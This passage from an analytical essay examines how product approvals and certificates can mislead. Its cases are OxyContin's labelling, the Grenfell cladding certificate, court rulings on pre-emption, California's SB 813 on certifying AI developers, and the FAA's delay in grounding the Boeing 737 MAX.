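A better label was not enough to stop Purdue's misleading promotion. Two advertisements for the drug appeared in the *Journal of the American Medical Association* more than a year after the 1995 sentence was removed from the label. In January 2003 the FDA sent Purdue a warning letter saying that they "grossly overstate" the drug's safety. The advertisements left out the boxed warning's information on abuse and addiction, and the limits of the indication. Purdue called this an honest misunderstanding and ran a corrected advertisement for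 three months in about 30 journals.

News of the deletion also did not reach everyone who had already learned the sentence. Purdue stopped distributing its promotional videos in 2001 but did not retrieve the copies doctors had. OxyContin prescriptions levelled off at about 7.2 million in 2002. The new label may have contributed, but bad publicity and a DEA crackdown came at the same time. Non-medical use continued to rise.

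### Why nobody tested the claim

The case shows how an untested idea can acquire official authority. Someone proposes a plausible hypothesis, the approver allows it into the label, and readers take it for a conclusion. Sales staff then repeat it as a finding. People can go on believing it for years unless someone has the job of testing it.

Nobody tested the claim on OxyContin's label. Purdue already had the claim, and a study could only have led to its removal. The FDA did not ask for a plan to monitor abuse when it approved the drug, and until 2007 it had no legal power to require manufacturers to run risk-management programmes. It oversaw advertising, but it had only 39 staff positions to cover all prescription drugs and received about 34,000 pieces of promotional material in a year. It reviewed one OxyContin video 20 months after receiving it, and only because GAO had asked about it.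 The DEA's data arrived too slowly and were not detailed enough to identify a single brand. This comes close to risk laundering but falls short of it because OxyContin remained in the most tightly controlled class of drugs that doctors can prescribe.

It would be too strict to demand that a label contain only what trials have proved. Doctors need to know about likely dangers before anyone has measured them, and few people would want the FDA to wait for a trial before advising patients not to crush a slow-release tablet. An unproven warning and an unproven reassurance have different costs, however. If the warning is wrong, some patients may go without a useful drug. If the reassurance is wrong, people relax their guard against a danger that is still there, and may not find out. So there is a good case for holding reassurances to a higher standard. (Warnings can misfire too. GAO thought that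 the one about crushing might have shown people how to misuse the drug.)

GAO recommended in 2003 that companies seeking approval for such drugs include a strategy for detecting abuse, and the FDA agreed. Such a strategy would at least have made someone responsible for finding out whether the claim was true.

### "Abuse-deterrent" tablets

In April 2010, the FDA approved a new version of OxyContin that was harder to crush and turned into a thick gel in water. This time the agency required Purdue to study whether the change reduced misuse. In April 2013, before those studies had settled the question, it let Purdue describe the tablets as abuse-deterrent. The FDA said the tablets' physical and chemical properties "are expected to make abuse via injection difficult" and to reduce snorting.

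The new claim had much better support than the old one. An FDA memo describes a trial that compared the two versions by having recreational opioid users who were not dependent snort crushed tablets of each. According to a footnote in the memo, the original product's labelling "did not include language on abuse-deterrent properties". This is technically fair, because the first tablets weren't designed to resist tampering. But a doctor who read in 1996 that delayed absorption was believed to reduce abuse might have struggled to distinguish that from a claim that the tablets deterred abuse.

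The reformulation also led to the end of the original approval, in a way that suited Purdue. The company had stopped distributing the old tablets in 2010. In July 2012 it petitioned the FDA, arguing that the tablets had been "safe and effective when taken as directed", but that it had withdrawn them for safety reasons and so generic manufacturers could no longer rely on their approval. The FDA decided in April 2013 that the withdrawal had been for safety reasons, and refused to accept generic copies. It formally withdrew the approval that August, at Purdue's request and without a hearing, according to FDA's *Purdue Pharma L.P.; Withdrawal of Approval of a New Drug Application* (2013). The approval was by then more than 17 years old, and the tablets had been off the market for three years.

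In October 2014, Purdue asked the FDA for a stronger claim about the new tablets. The FDA scheduled a public meeting for the following July, where its outside advisers would discuss the evidence, and sent Purdue the briefing papers in June. Purdue then withdrew its request, and the FDA cancelled the meeting. In 2016 the agency ordered further studies, and it received the last of them in September 2019.

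The advisers finally met in September 2020, and Brillient Corporation gives the results of their three votes:

| Did the evidence show that the new tablets reduced… | Result |
|---|---|
| misuse by non-oral routes, such as snorting and injection? | Yes, 20 to 7 |
| misuse of OxyContin overall? | No, 26 to 2 |
| the risk of opioid overdose? | No, 26 to 1, with one abstention |

The first vote relied largely on a survey of people who were entering addiction treatment or being assessed for it. In the other two votes, the advisers saw no compelling evidence of a benefit, which does not show that there was none. They spent much of their discussion on the poor quality of the data. They also agreed that some people had probably switched to heroin and other opioids because of the new tablets, although a study by FDA researchers found no evidence that the change had contributed to heroin use.

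The 2013 label was therefore broadly right about snorting and injection. Its weakness was the term "abuse-deterrent", which is easy to remember without the list of routes it applies to. People can still become addicted to tablets they swallow whole, or take too many of them. The advisers discussed dropping the term because prescribers mistakenly believed these were "safe opioids", much as most physicians in a survey misread the FDA's word "breakthrough". Assigning somebody to test the claim was an improvement on 1995, but the answer took ten years, and doctors prescribed the tablets throughout.

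### The label changes of 2025

On July 31, 2025, the FDA told the makers of all opioid painkillers to change their labels, including by removing the phrase "extended treatment period", so that nobody would conclude that there were data to support taking opioids indefinitely. The FDA had allowed labeling to suggest this, in slightly different words, since 2001. Its commissioner, Marty Makary, called the change "long-overdue". In its press release, the FDA acknowledged that it had first approved OxyContin without study data to support long-term use in many of the groups of patients who went on to receive it.

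The new labels draw on two studies that the FDA had required manufacturers to conduct. The first began recruiting in 2017, more than 20 years after OxyContin's approval. It followed two groups, of 978 and 1,244 patients, who had recently started long-term opioid treatment. Within a year, between 1% and 6% had developed a moderate to severe opioid addiction, and about 22% had begun to misuse their medicine, for instance by taking it differently than prescribed.

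The original label described addiction as "rare", and Purdue's video put the rate below 1%. On the European Commission's scale for drug labels, "rare" means at most 1 in 1,000, and even the lowest estimate in the new study is ten times that limit. The comparison is slightly unfair because the study covered only long-term users, and most people who take opioids stop much sooner. But the 2001 indication was written for long-term users.

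The second study looked back at patients who started long-term treatment between 2006 and 2016. Depending on the site, between 1.5% and 4% had an opioid overdose within five years, and about 17% of first overdoses were fatal. These figures are uncertain because the researchers lost track of about 80% of the patients and may have selected people at lower risk. Neither study can establish whether the pain relief is worth the danger. The FDA has required a randomised trial of long-term opioid use to answer that question, but the trial was still to come when the agency ordered the new labels.

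## How buyers, inspectors and courts rely on certificates

A doctor who trusted OxyContin's label could still see how the drug affected her own patients. On a large building project, the architects, contractors and inspectors may all rely on one certificate, each assuming that someone else has looked at the evidence behind it. This happened at Grenfell Tower, a London block of flats where a fire killed 72 people in June 2017.

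### The certificate for the Grenfell cladding

Contractors had recently covered the tower in Reynobond 55 PE, a panel made of two thin aluminium sheets bonded to a 3 mm core of polyethylene, a plastic that burns readily. These panels were the main reason the fire spread so fast, according to the Grenfell Tower Inquiry's *The testing and marketing of key products* (2024). Arconic made them in France and sold them in Britain with a certificate from the British Board of Agrément (BBA), a commercial body that assesses building products. The company had noticed that British housing projects always required a BBA certificate, and it thought these projects could be half its British market.

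Builders can rivet the panels flat to a frame or hang them on rails as shallow folded trays called cassettes. Grenfell Tower had cassettes. In December 2004 a French laboratory tested both forms for Arconic. European fire classes run from A1, for materials that do not burn, down to F. The riveted panel achieved class B, which British guidance accepted on tall buildings. The laboratory stopped the cassette test after 850 seconds because the panel was giving off too much heat. Arconic treated that result as a fluke, told customers that the panel was class B in either form, and did not test cassettes again until 2011.

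When Arconic applied for the certificate, the British fire tests it cited covered only a fire-retardant version of the panel. In May 2007 the BBA asked for data on the standard version. Arconic sent the test result for the riveted form, calling it "the fire reaction certificate" for the product, and did not mention the cassette test, although its contract required it to disclose all its test data. In January 2008 the BBA issued a certificate that covered the riveted and cassette forms without distinguishing between them.

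| What a reader would take from the certificate | What the BBA had seen |
|---|---|
| Riveted panels are European class B | One test of riveted panels, which the Inquiry thought unrepresentative of real use |
| Cassettes are European class B | No test of cassettes |
| The standard panel meets Class 0, the British standard | British tests of the fire-retardant version, and the riveted European result |
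| The back of the panel meets Class 0 | A test of Reynolux, a solid aluminium sheet |

The BBA wrote that the panels "may be regarded as having a Class 0 surface". One of its managers told the Inquiry that this meant only that government guidance allowed class B and Class 0 products in the same places, not that the panels had achieved Class 0. But the BBA used the same phrase in other certificates for panels that had passed the Class 0 tests, so readers could not tell which meaning applied. They could overlook the qualification as easily as "is believed to" on OxyContin's first label.

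The BBA also argued that anyone who read the whole fire section would have seen that the British tests were on "a fire retardant sample". This is partly fair, and the Inquiry agreed that a competent professional should have read it all. A careful reader would also have noticed that the results might not apply to other colours. The BBA regarded the certificate as covering three finishes, and neither of the colours chosen for Grenfell was among them. But even a careful reader could not have learned about the failed cassette test from the certificate.

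### The reviews

The BBA reviewed its certificates at least every three years. It finished its first review of the Reynobond certificate on 24 June 2011, using documents from Arconic that did not include the cassette test. Five days later, the French laboratory told Arconic that it had stopped a second cassette test early, again because of the heat. The cassettes were eventually rated class E, which a Spanish customer described as "close to spontaneous combustion". Arconic did not tell the BBA. In July 2011, Claude Wehrle of Arconic's technical sales team noted that cassettes behaved badly in fire but that "we can still work with national regulations who are not as restrictive".

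In January 2014 Arconic had the standard panel reclassified as class E in both forms, and Wehrle then told the sales staff to stop using class B. The British sales representative read his message but did not pass it on to her customers. In April she sent the BBA certificate to Harley, the cladding contractor for Grenfell Tower, and Harley forwarded it to the main contractor and the architects. The Inquiry found that she thought it was enough that the product had a certificate.

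By then the BBA was attempting its second review. Between October 2013 and January 2015 it wrote to Arconic at least twelve times, asking among other things for confirmation that nothing had happened to invalidate the certificate, but never received that confirmation. The first reviewer left, and her successor had a degree in materials engineering but no experience of cladding or fire regulations. Nobody at the BBA was an expert on how materials react to fire. On 22 January 2015, senior staff decided to finish the review using Arconic's brochures, data sheets and other public information. The French laboratory had apparently posted the latest ratings (class C for riveted panels and E for cassettes) on its website the month before, but the BBA missed them.

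The Inquiry called this decision "inexplicable", though staff suggested that the review was late and there was a backlog. The BBA had the power to suspend the certificate, but at the time it did not suspend certificates for a company's failure to reply. Arconic's order for the Grenfell panels was confirmed eight weeks later, on 18 March 2015. A suspension in January might have made the contractors ask questions, although nobody can know whether they would have chosen a different panel.

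The BBA's closing report recommended reissuing the certificate with revised text. Arconic accepted a contract for the work, but the BBA never completed it. In late 2016, aware of cladding fires abroad, the BBA decided that certificates for this type of panel should exclude buildings over 18 metres unless the maker had better evidence. It planned to add the restriction whenever it next reissued each certificate, and did not publicise the decision. It was still working on the Reynobond certificate when Grenfell Tower burned. Three days after the fire, a confidential email to BBA board members described the certificate as "2008 vintage" and the organisation as being in a "reasonable position", according to The Independent's *Grenfell cladding had ‘vintage safety certificate’ at time of deadly fire*.

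The BBA then suspended the certificate briefly, because Arconic had again failed to respond. In August 2017 it reissued the certificate with the standard panel still listed as class B. The BBA learned of the 2004 cassette test only in November 2018, from an expert's report to the Inquiry. It suspended the certificate again that month and withdrew it in March 2019.

### Why nobody else checked

Heath reports in *Grenfell Tower Inquiry diary week 28* that contractors and building control officers said they had trusted the products because of their BBA certificates. Arconic argued that the designer was responsible for deciding whether its panel suited the building. Its sales representative assumed that others on the project would consider the risks. Yet in May 2013, after a cladding fire in Dubai, she had written to several fabricators saying that Arconic followed each project and could "offer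 the right Reynobond specification". The Inquiry found that Arconic had no intention of giving such advice, but her message gave customers another reason not to check for themselves.

The fullest record of how inspectors reasoned concerns a different product, K15 foam, which made up only about 5% of the insulation on Grenfell Tower. British guidance called for insulation on buildings over 18 metres to be of "limited combustibility", unless the whole wall system had passed a large-scale fire test. K15 is combustible. Its maker, Kingspan, had passed one such test, in 2005, on a wall faced with boards that nobody would use on a real building. Even so, the BBA said in its certificate for K15 that builders could use the foam in line with the guidance, and advised consulting Kingspan about tall buildings.

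NHBC, a private body that checked new buildings against the regulations, had accepted K15 for years because of that certificate. In November 2013 one of its managers, John Lewis, told a colleague that K15 was acceptable only in a wall identical to the one tested, so NHBC should not be accepting it in most of the schemes it was approving. None of his colleagues disagreed. But two weeks later Lewis advised that NHBC was in principle obliged to accept the BBA's statement. He followed the certificate's direction to ask Kingspan for its evidence, and Kingspan referred him back to the certificate.

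At a meeting in January 2014, Kingspan showed NHBC a video of a blowlamp flame on a piece of the foam. The BBA removed the statement and the advice from the certificate that month, but NHBC kept accepting K15 in projects that had already begun. NHBC never asked the BBA what the original statement was based on. Lewis told the Inquiry that refusing K15 would have had a massive effect on the industry, and that council inspectors would probably have approved it anyway.

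By this point, NHBC's specialists no longer believed the certificate, so it gave them no false assurance. Their use of it was closer to risk laundering, because it let them treat a question as settled when they knew it was not.

NHBC was stricter with a newer foam, Celotex RS5000, which made up most of the insulation on Grenfell Tower. Celotex launched it in August 2014 on the basis of one large-scale test. It had added magnesium oxide boards to the test wall and left them out of its description. NHBC did not know about the boards, but it still refused to accept that one test justified using RS5000 on tall buildings generally, and rejected it on a building in Deptford where it had already been installed. As far as NHBC knew, the evidence for the two foams was much the same, but only K15 had a BBA certificate and years of past approvals. NHBC had also become more alert to the problem by 2014,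 so the certificate may not explain all of the difference.

### Arconic's dishonesty and the BBA's carelessness

The Inquiry criticised Arconic and the BBA for different things. It concluded that Arconic had deliberately and dishonestly concealed how much worse the cassettes performed. Wehrle, who declined to give oral evidence, said in a written statement that the 2004 cassette test was a single sample and not a valid classification, and that Arconic had relied on the BBA to ask for whatever else it needed. His emails are hard to reconcile with this account. In 2010 he told colleagues that the cassettes' failure to meet class B was something to keep "VERY CONFIDENTIAL". By 2015 he was also urging Arconic, without success, to stop selling panels with the plastic core.

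The BBA fell short in competence and persistence. It agreed to certify the panel as it left the factory, although the European fire test could only be done on a finished riveted or cassette panel. It asked BRE, a research body with fire-testing expertise, for advice about the back of the panel, then cancelled the request. Its reviewers did not go back to the original fire data because the process did not require them to.

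The Inquiry had little doubt that the BBA would have amended the misleading certificate if Arconic had disclosed the cassette test results. Even without that disclosure, the BBA might have avoided the error by checking more carefully. The French report on the riveted panel stated that class B applied only to that form, so the BBA could have noticed that it had no data on cassettes and refused to cover them until someone tested one.

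### Short explanations

The BBA's defence was that the limits were there for anyone who read far enough. Research on medicines suggests that limits are more useful when stated briefly and prominently. In a 2011 trial, a short explanation steered more people towards a drug with a longer track record. Lisa Schwartz and Steven Woloshin randomly assigned 2,944 American adults to different explanations, according to Medical Xpress' *U.S. public may not be aware of important uncertainties about drug benefits* (2011). Global Family Doctor's *Communicating uncertainties about prescription drugs to the public* reports that the explanations worked equally well whether or not they told people what to do.

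Schwartz and Woloshin acknowledge that the choices were hypothetical. They still recommended that the FDA communicate more effectively what it does not know, and pointed out that the explanations were short enough for a television advertisement, Medical Xpress reports. Such explanations would probably help professionals too, since they also overestimate what approval means. A line on the front of the Reynobond certificate stating that the BBA had seen no fire test of the cassettes might have prompted a busy architect to ask for one.

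It would have made less difference to NHBC, which already knew that the evidence for K15 was thin. An inspector in that position needs a reason to refuse, and the prospect of a lawsuit could be one.

### When approval bars a lawsuit

In the United States, approval can determine whether an injured person may sue. Most injury claims arise under state law, and federal law overrides state law where the two conflict, a doctrine called pre-emption. Companies therefore argue that a state jury cannot hold them liable for selling a product exactly as a federal agency approved it.

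This argument succeeded in *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008). Charles Riegel's doctor inflated a Medtronic balloon catheter in Riegel's coronary artery to a higher pressure than the label allowed. The catheter burst, and Riegel needed emergency bypass surgery. The FDA had approved the catheter through its most demanding route for devices, and federal law bars states from imposing safety requirements on such devices that differ from the federal ones. The Supreme Court ruled 8–1 that a verdict against the catheter's design or label would amount to such a requirement. Patients can still sue if the company broke the FDA's own rules.

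The Court had reached a different result in *Medtronic v. Lohr* (1996), which concerned a pacemaker part sold under 510(k) clearance. The FDA had only compared the part with an older one, so it had set no safety requirement that a verdict could contradict. Together, the two rulings tie a company's protection to what the agency examined before the product went on sale. This is sensible, but under *Riegel* a company can keep its protection while evidence against its design builds up.

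In *Wyeth v. Levine* (2009), however, the Supreme Court ruled six to three that a patient could sue over a drug's warning even though the FDA had approved the label. It upheld an award to Diana Levine, a musician who lost her forearm to gangrene after a clinic injected her with Phenergan, an anti-nausea drug, by a method that allowed it to reach an artery. The label warned of this danger but did not rule out the method. The law on medicines has no clause like the one on devices, and Wyeth could have strengthened the warning without waiting for the FDA's permission. The Court reasoned that manufacturers know more about their drugs than the FDA does, especially once the drugs are on sale, and that lawsuits uncover unknown hazards. Two years later, in *PLIVA v. Mensing*, it barred similar claims against makers of generic drugs because they have to copy the brand-name label, so a patient's right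 to sue over a warning can depend on whether the pharmacist dispensed the brand-name drug or a generic.

When a court dismisses a claim at the outset, evidence may be lost along with it. A claimant whose case goes ahead can usually demand the company's internal documents and question its staff under oath, which doctors and certifiers can't do. After the Grenfell fire, the BBA asked Arconic for its test reports on the standard panel, and Arconic refused on the grounds that the certificate no longer covered that product. The police had to use European Investigation Orders to get documents from Arconic's French offices, and then shared them with the Inquiry. Arconic's president accepted that, without the fire, the 2004 cassette test would probably have stayed secret. A public inquiry is not a lawsuit, but both can force a company to hand over what it would not volunteer. (Lawsuits do this unreliably,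 because companies often settle on condition that the documents remain confidential.)

There is a serious case for protecting makers of approved products from lawsuits. An agency such as the FDA weighs a product's harms against its benefits for everyone who might use it, but a jury sees one injured person and none of the people the product helped. Juries in fifty states could in effect demand fifty different labels. Companies that fear lawsuits may add so many warnings that doctors stop reading them, or may abandon good products. The maker of the morning-sickness drug Bendectin withdrew it from the American market in 1983, facing a wave of lawsuits that claimed it caused birth defects. Later research did not support the claims, and in 2013 the FDA approved the same combination of ingredients again.

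These are good reasons for courts to defer to an agency on a question that it considered with the evidence in front of it, but they are much weaker if the agency never considered the question or the company withheld the evidence. In *Merck v. Albrecht* (2019), the Supreme Court applied roughly this distinction to medicines. A company that claims the FDA would have rejected a warning must show that it had fully informed the agency of the reasons for that warning, a kind of test that Arconic could not have met.

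### Suing the certifier

When a private firm has given the approval, injured people may try to sue that firm. Many women with breast implants made by Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP) sued its certifier, TÜV Rheinland. They had a strong reason to do so, because PIP went out of business in 2010.

One German patient sought €40,000, arguing that TÜV Rheinland would have discovered the wrong silicone if it had looked at PIP's delivery notes and invoices. In *Schmitt v. TÜV Rheinland* (2017), the EU's Court of Justice ruled that a certifier had no general duty to make surprise inspections, test devices or examine business records. But if it had evidence that a device might not meet the requirements, it had to take all necessary steps to find out. The Court left it to national law whether patients could claim damages. The German courts rejected this patient's claim, while French appeal courts found in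 2021 that TÜV Rheinland had been negligent. TÜV Rheinland says PIP deceived it as well.

The weakness of the European rule is that a certifier that rarely checks is unlikely to find evidence that triggers the duty. The rule might still have helped in a case like Grenfell, since a client's failure to answer a dozen letters is arguably a warning. Stricter liability would give certifiers more reason to check, but a certifier that had to pay for every defect it missed would need to charge like an insurer, and smaller manufacturers might not be able to afford that.

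### Legal protection for certified AI developers

In 2025 California considered giving AI developers a legal defence based on private certification. The original version of SB 813, a bill by state senator Jerry McNerney, would have had the attorney general designate private "multistakeholder regulatory organizations" to certify AI models and applications. A developer sued for personal injury or property damage could then have defended itself by showing that its product was certified at the time of the injury, except against claims of intentional misconduct.

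Certification under the bill was meant to show that a developer had exercised "heightened care", and legal protection would have given developers a reason to seek it. The bill also addressed some of the faults in the BBA's system. Each certifier would have needed a plan stating what its certificates covered, how long they lasted and which updates to a model would require a new one, and would have had to decertify models that fell short. The attorney general could have revoked a certifier's designation if a model it had certified caused significant harm.

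The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025), an analysis for a hearing that April, warned that immunity discourages care and forces injured people to absorb losses they are not responsible for. It also found the checks on certifiers weak, because the bill set no threshold for their independence from the AI industry, had them audit their own independence, and gave the attorney general no power to change their plans. Fathom, the organisation sponsoring the bill, told the committee that only a handful of bodies were likely to qualify and that it was one of them. The California Chamber of Commerce and the Consumer Attorneys of California opposed the bill.

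Grenfell illustrates a further problem with a defence that depends on holding a certificate at the time of the injury. The Reynobond certificate was still in force on the night of the fire, so under such a rule the victims would have had to prove intentional misconduct, using documents that Arconic had kept to itself. A developer that discovered a dangerous flaw after certification would also have more reason to keep quiet, because it could lose both its certificate and its legal defence by reporting the flaw.

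By January 2026 the legislature had changed SB 813 so that a state commission would designate "independent verification organizations", according to a floor analysis from the California Legislature. By June it had also removed the defence for certified developers, judging by the provisions listed in the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2026). The Assembly passed the bill by 67 votes to 6 on 30 August, according to LegiScan's *CA SB813*. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it on 9 September with a companion bill, AB 1405. AB 1405 requires California to set up a registry of AI auditors by January 2029, after which only registered auditors may carry out the audits it covers, according to Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026). OpenAI supported both bills. The Business Software Alliance, a trade association, opposed them because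 it feared California would create a separate regime while national and international standards were still developing.

The new audits could still create false assurance. Xinhua reports that both laws define a covered audit as an assessment of the internal controls, processes or systems needed to comply with state law. A developer could pass one without anybody having established that its model is safe, and customers may not notice the difference. The June version of SB 813 required the commission to publish a notice that its standards were not an endorsement of any AI system. But customers would not learn from that notice what an auditor had tested, and despite a similar disclaimer about a drug's legal status, many cancer patients overestimated how much the drug had been tested.

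Even without a special defence, a developer can show a jury a good audit as evidence that it took care. American juries can generally give weight to compliance with a standard without being bound by it. The injured person's lawyers could then ask what the auditor examined and what the developer did not disclose.

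## Why regulators are slow to reverse an approval

Regulators are often slow to withdraw or narrow their own approval of a product when evidence of harm reaches them, a step known as self-reversal. In the Grenfell case, the certifier left its certificate in force even after the maker had failed to answer a dozen letters. The FAA, a much larger and more expert body, let the Boeing 737 MAX keep flying for more than four months after a crash that killed 189 people, and grounded it only after a second crash had killed 157 more.

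### From the first crash to the grounding

The MAX has larger engines than earlier 737s, which tend to pitch its nose up when the wings meet the air at a steep angle. Boeing therefore added software called MCAS (Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System) that pushes the nose back down without any command from the pilots. The original MCAS read the angle from only one sensor at a time. If that sensor wrongly showed a steep angle, MCAS pushed the nose down, then did so again five seconds after the pilots last corrected it.

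The FAA certified the MAX in March 2017. On 29 October 2018, Lion Air flight 610 crashed into the Java Sea 13 minutes after leaving Jakarta. A faulty sensor had set off MCAS more than 20 times, according to the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), which the committee's Democratic staff wrote after an 18-month investigation. Most MAX pilots had never heard of MCAS. In 2016 the FAA had agreed to Boeing's request to leave it out of the flight manual.

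On 7 November the FAA sent airlines an emergency directive telling pilots to treat unexpected nose-down movement as a "runaway stabilizer", a familiar fault for which they already had a procedure. The FAA removed a mention of MCAS from a draft because it thought an unfamiliar term might confuse crews in an emergency. Boeing described the system to airlines on 10 November, after many of them had asked. At a tense meeting with American Airlines pilots on 27 November, a Boeing official predicted that a software fix would take "maybe six weeks-ish". The FAA later expected the fix by July 2019.

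In January 2019 the FAA office that oversees Boeing began to review how it had certified MCAS. Its draft report, dated 8 February, identified no non-compliance by Boeing, only some assumptions that the FAA had accepted and some room for improvement. The FAA never finished the report. On 14 February the FAA's head of safety, Ali Bahrami, briefed two leading members of the House committee, who say that he and his colleagues described the Lion Air crash as a "one-off". Boeing delivered nearly 150 more of the aircraft between the two crashes, bringing the fleet to 387.

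Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 crashed on 10 March 2019, six minutes after take-off. By 12 March regulators in China, Australia, Britain, France, Germany and several other countries had grounded the MAX. That evening the acting head of the FAA said that its review of the data "provides no basis to order grounding the aircraft". The next morning Boeing showed FAA officials the flight paths of the two crashes, overlaid. It also reported that wreckage in Ethiopia showed the wing flaps had been retracted, as they must be for MCAS to operate. The FAA grounded the fleet at 3 p.m. that day.

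The three days of hesitation in March harmed nobody, but the preceding four months are harder to explain because the FAA had already quantified the danger.

### The risk analysis of December 2018

The FAA made its estimate on 3 December 2018, using a procedure called the Transport Airplane Risk Assessment Methodology (TARAM). Congress later had the procedure reviewed by outside experts, and their report, the National Academies' *Evaluation of the Transport Airplane Risk Assessment Methodology* (2022), sets out the calculation. In simplified form it is a product of three numbers:

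expected deaths = expected number of failures × chance that a failure ends in a crash × deaths per crash

For the MAX, the FAA assumed an eventual fleet of 4,800 aircraft and, with the directive in force, a wrong response from only 1 crew in 100 when MCAS misfired. On those assumptions, and with no change to the software, it projected 15.4 fatal crashes and 2,921 deaths over the life of the fleet, The Columbian reports. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure gives that life as 30 years, while Marco Eagle's *FAA had predicted Boeing 737 Max would have 15 more fatal crashes* (2019) gives about 45. The published scan of the FAA's own form does not make clear which figure is correct. The difference affects only the average rate, which is one crash every two years over the shorter period or one every three over the longer.

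The FAA's guideline calls for corrective action if a defect would cause more than 0.02 fatal accidents over the life of a fleet, and 15.4 is 770 times that. The FAA uses this comparison to decide whether a defect needs fixing, and nobody disputed that this one did. It uses a separate limit, three expected deaths during the period of the fix, to decide whether aircraft may fly in the meantime. The FAA's figure for this period appears to be 2.01, although the scan of the form in the published hearing record is poor (House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, 2020). The form describes the risk to the fleet as "sufficiently low to allow continued operations" until airlines had the new software.

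The projection of 15 crashes covered thousands of aircraft over decades, while the interim figure covered a few hundred aircraft for about eight months, so the two conflict less than they seem to. The projection works out at about 190 deaths per crash, so the interim figure of 2.01 expected deaths means roughly a 1-in-100 chance of another crash before the fix. The FAA therefore accepted what it believed was a small risk of one more crash. Some of the coverage wrongly implied that it had knowingly accepted 15.

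That belief depended heavily on the assumption about pilots. The formula multiplies its inputs, so doubling the share of crews who respond wrongly doubles the expected deaths. If 2.01 is the right reading, the result would have been over the limit if 1.5 crews in 100 responded wrongly.

| Crews assumed to respond wrongly | Expected deaths before the fix | Fatal crashes over the fleet's life |
|---|---|---|
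| 1 in 100 (the FAA's assumption) | 2 | 15 |
| 1 in 50 | 4 | 31 |
| 1 in 10 | 20 | 154 |

Little evidence supported the figure of 1 in 100. Robert Jones, a former FAA safety engineer, told The Columbian that he once chose the same figure for a different aircraft problem. He asked several FAA pilots, got wildly different answers, and settled on it as a reasonable average. He said the method "takes something that's really qualitative and makes it look quantitative".

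The little evidence available pointed to a higher figure. In 2012 one of Boeing's test pilots took more than ten seconds to respond to a misfiring MCAS in a simulator, and judged the result "catastrophic". FAA guidance assumes that pilots react to a runaway stabilizer in four seconds. Boeing could find no record of having told the FAA about the test. But the FAA did know about Lion Air, where two crews had met the fault in the same aircraft on consecutive days. The first landed safely and the second crashed. In the FAA's defense, neither crew had seen the directive.

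A cruder estimate, based only on the aircraft's record, would have been 1.5 crashes between early December and the end of July, compared with the FAA's 0.01. In the 17 months before the first crash, the fleet grew from nothing to about 240 aircraft and accumulated roughly 2,000 aircraft-months of service. If it kept growing by 30 aircraft a month, it would add about 3,000 more by the end of July, which gives 1.5 crashes at the same rate. One crash is a poor basis for a rate, and the true rate could easily have been ten times lower. Even then, the directive would have had to prevent about 93% of crashes to bring the risk down to the FAA's figure. According to Ethiopia's investigators, the Ethiopian crew used the cut-out switches that the procedure prescribed and then could not move the stabilizer by hand.

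### The FAA's defence and the later reviews

An FAA representative said in the Washington Examiner's *'Clear from the beginning'* that "it was clear from the beginning that an unsafe condition existed," and added that such analyses often overstate the danger of a crash. The agency had warned pilots within ten days and decided that Boeing must change the software. Boeing told FlightGlobal that its own analysis agreed with the FAA's and that the timetable for the fix was consistent with established process.

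This defence is stronger than the FAA's critics tend to acknowledge. The US Department of Transportation then valued a prevented death at about $10 million, so preventing two expected deaths was worth about $20 million. Grounding the fleet until July would have cost far more. Even a regulator with no reluctance to reverse an approval might have made the same decision if it believed the estimate of two deaths. Any explanation of the FAA's slowness therefore has to include why it believed that estimate.

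Weaknesses in the FAA's risk-assessment method partly explain why the agency is slow to reverse an approval. The National Academies made 13 recommendations for improving the method. The FAA's handbook gave no guidance on uncertainty, so officials compared a single number, rather than a range, with a limit. The method had no proper way to assess how reliably crews perform, and the agency had only one recognised expert in it. The reviewers could not say how far these weaknesses had affected the MAX decision because, according to the National Academies' preface, FAA management declined to discuss that analysis with them.

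But a poor method could have erred in either direction, and it doesn't explain why nobody seems to have pressed the point about pilots during the four months. Some explanations for that kind of reluctance fit the MAX better than others.

### Blame and reputation

The political scientist Daniel Carpenter argues in *Reputation and Power* (2010), a history of the FDA, that a regulator's power depends on its reputation among the companies it regulates, the professions, politicians and the public. A company accepts an expensive demand for another trial partly because everyone regards the agency as competent. Withdrawing a product damages that reputation because it suggests that the agency should not have approved the product. He also describes how the staff who decided on new drugs came to hold the FDA's prestige and formal power, so the staff who monitored drugs already on the market had trouble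 getting their way.

Economists have a similar theory about individuals, based on what they call career concerns. Suppose that half the officials in an agency are skilled, that 5% of the products skilled officials approve turn out to be dangerous, and that for the others the figure is 15%. An observer who knows only that an official has reversed an approval should lower the chance that she is skilled from 50% to 25%:

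(0.5 × 0.05) ÷ (0.5 × 0.05 + 0.5 × 0.15) = 0.25

An official's reputation doesn't change if she does nothing about a problem and it never comes out, so one who cared only about her reputation would keep quiet unless she thought exposure likely. Canice Prendergast and Lars Stole, in *Impetuous Youngsters and Jaded Old-Timers* (1996), show how the effect of concern for reputation changes over a career. New managers overreact to fresh information to look quick to learn. Later they underreact, because changing course would imply that they had been wrong.

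On the personal version of this theory, the MAX is a poor example. Bahrami joined the FAA as its head of safety in July 2017, four months after it had certified the aircraft, so he had no decision of his own to defend. The agency also conceded within days that the design had to change, which is hardly the behaviour of people who can't admit a mistake. (They did not have to call it their own mistake. A directive about a faulty sensor implies much less about the original approval than a grounding does.)

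Carpenter's version, which is about the agency as a whole, fits better. A finding of "no noncompliance" let the FAA accept that the aircraft needed changing without accepting that its certification had gone wrong. His theory also implies that an agency should stop being reluctant to reverse an approval once doing nothing becomes more embarrassing. In March 2019 the FAA grounded the MAX when it was almost the only regulator still letting it fly. But Boeing's new data arrived the same morning, so we can't tell from the timing whether embarrassment or evidence was decisive.

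The House committee's staff preferred another explanation, "regulatory capture", meaning that the FAA had come to serve the company it regulated. They pointed out that Bahrami had spent the four years before his return at a trade association that represents Boeing. Capture and fear of criticism can produce the same behaviour, but Clare Leaver's *Bureaucratic Minimal Squawk Behavior* (2009) distinguishes between them in a study of the American state commissions that regulate electricity prices. If companies gradually win over their regulators, commissioners with longer terms should be softer on them, whereas if commissioners mainly fear that an angry company will draw attention to their mistakes, those with longer terms should be tougher, because they have less to fear in the near future. Leaver found that longer terms were associated with more price reviews and lower household bills. Electricity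 pricing is very different from aviation safety, but the result is a reason not to assume that a timid regulator has been captured.

### Whether approvers should judge their own work

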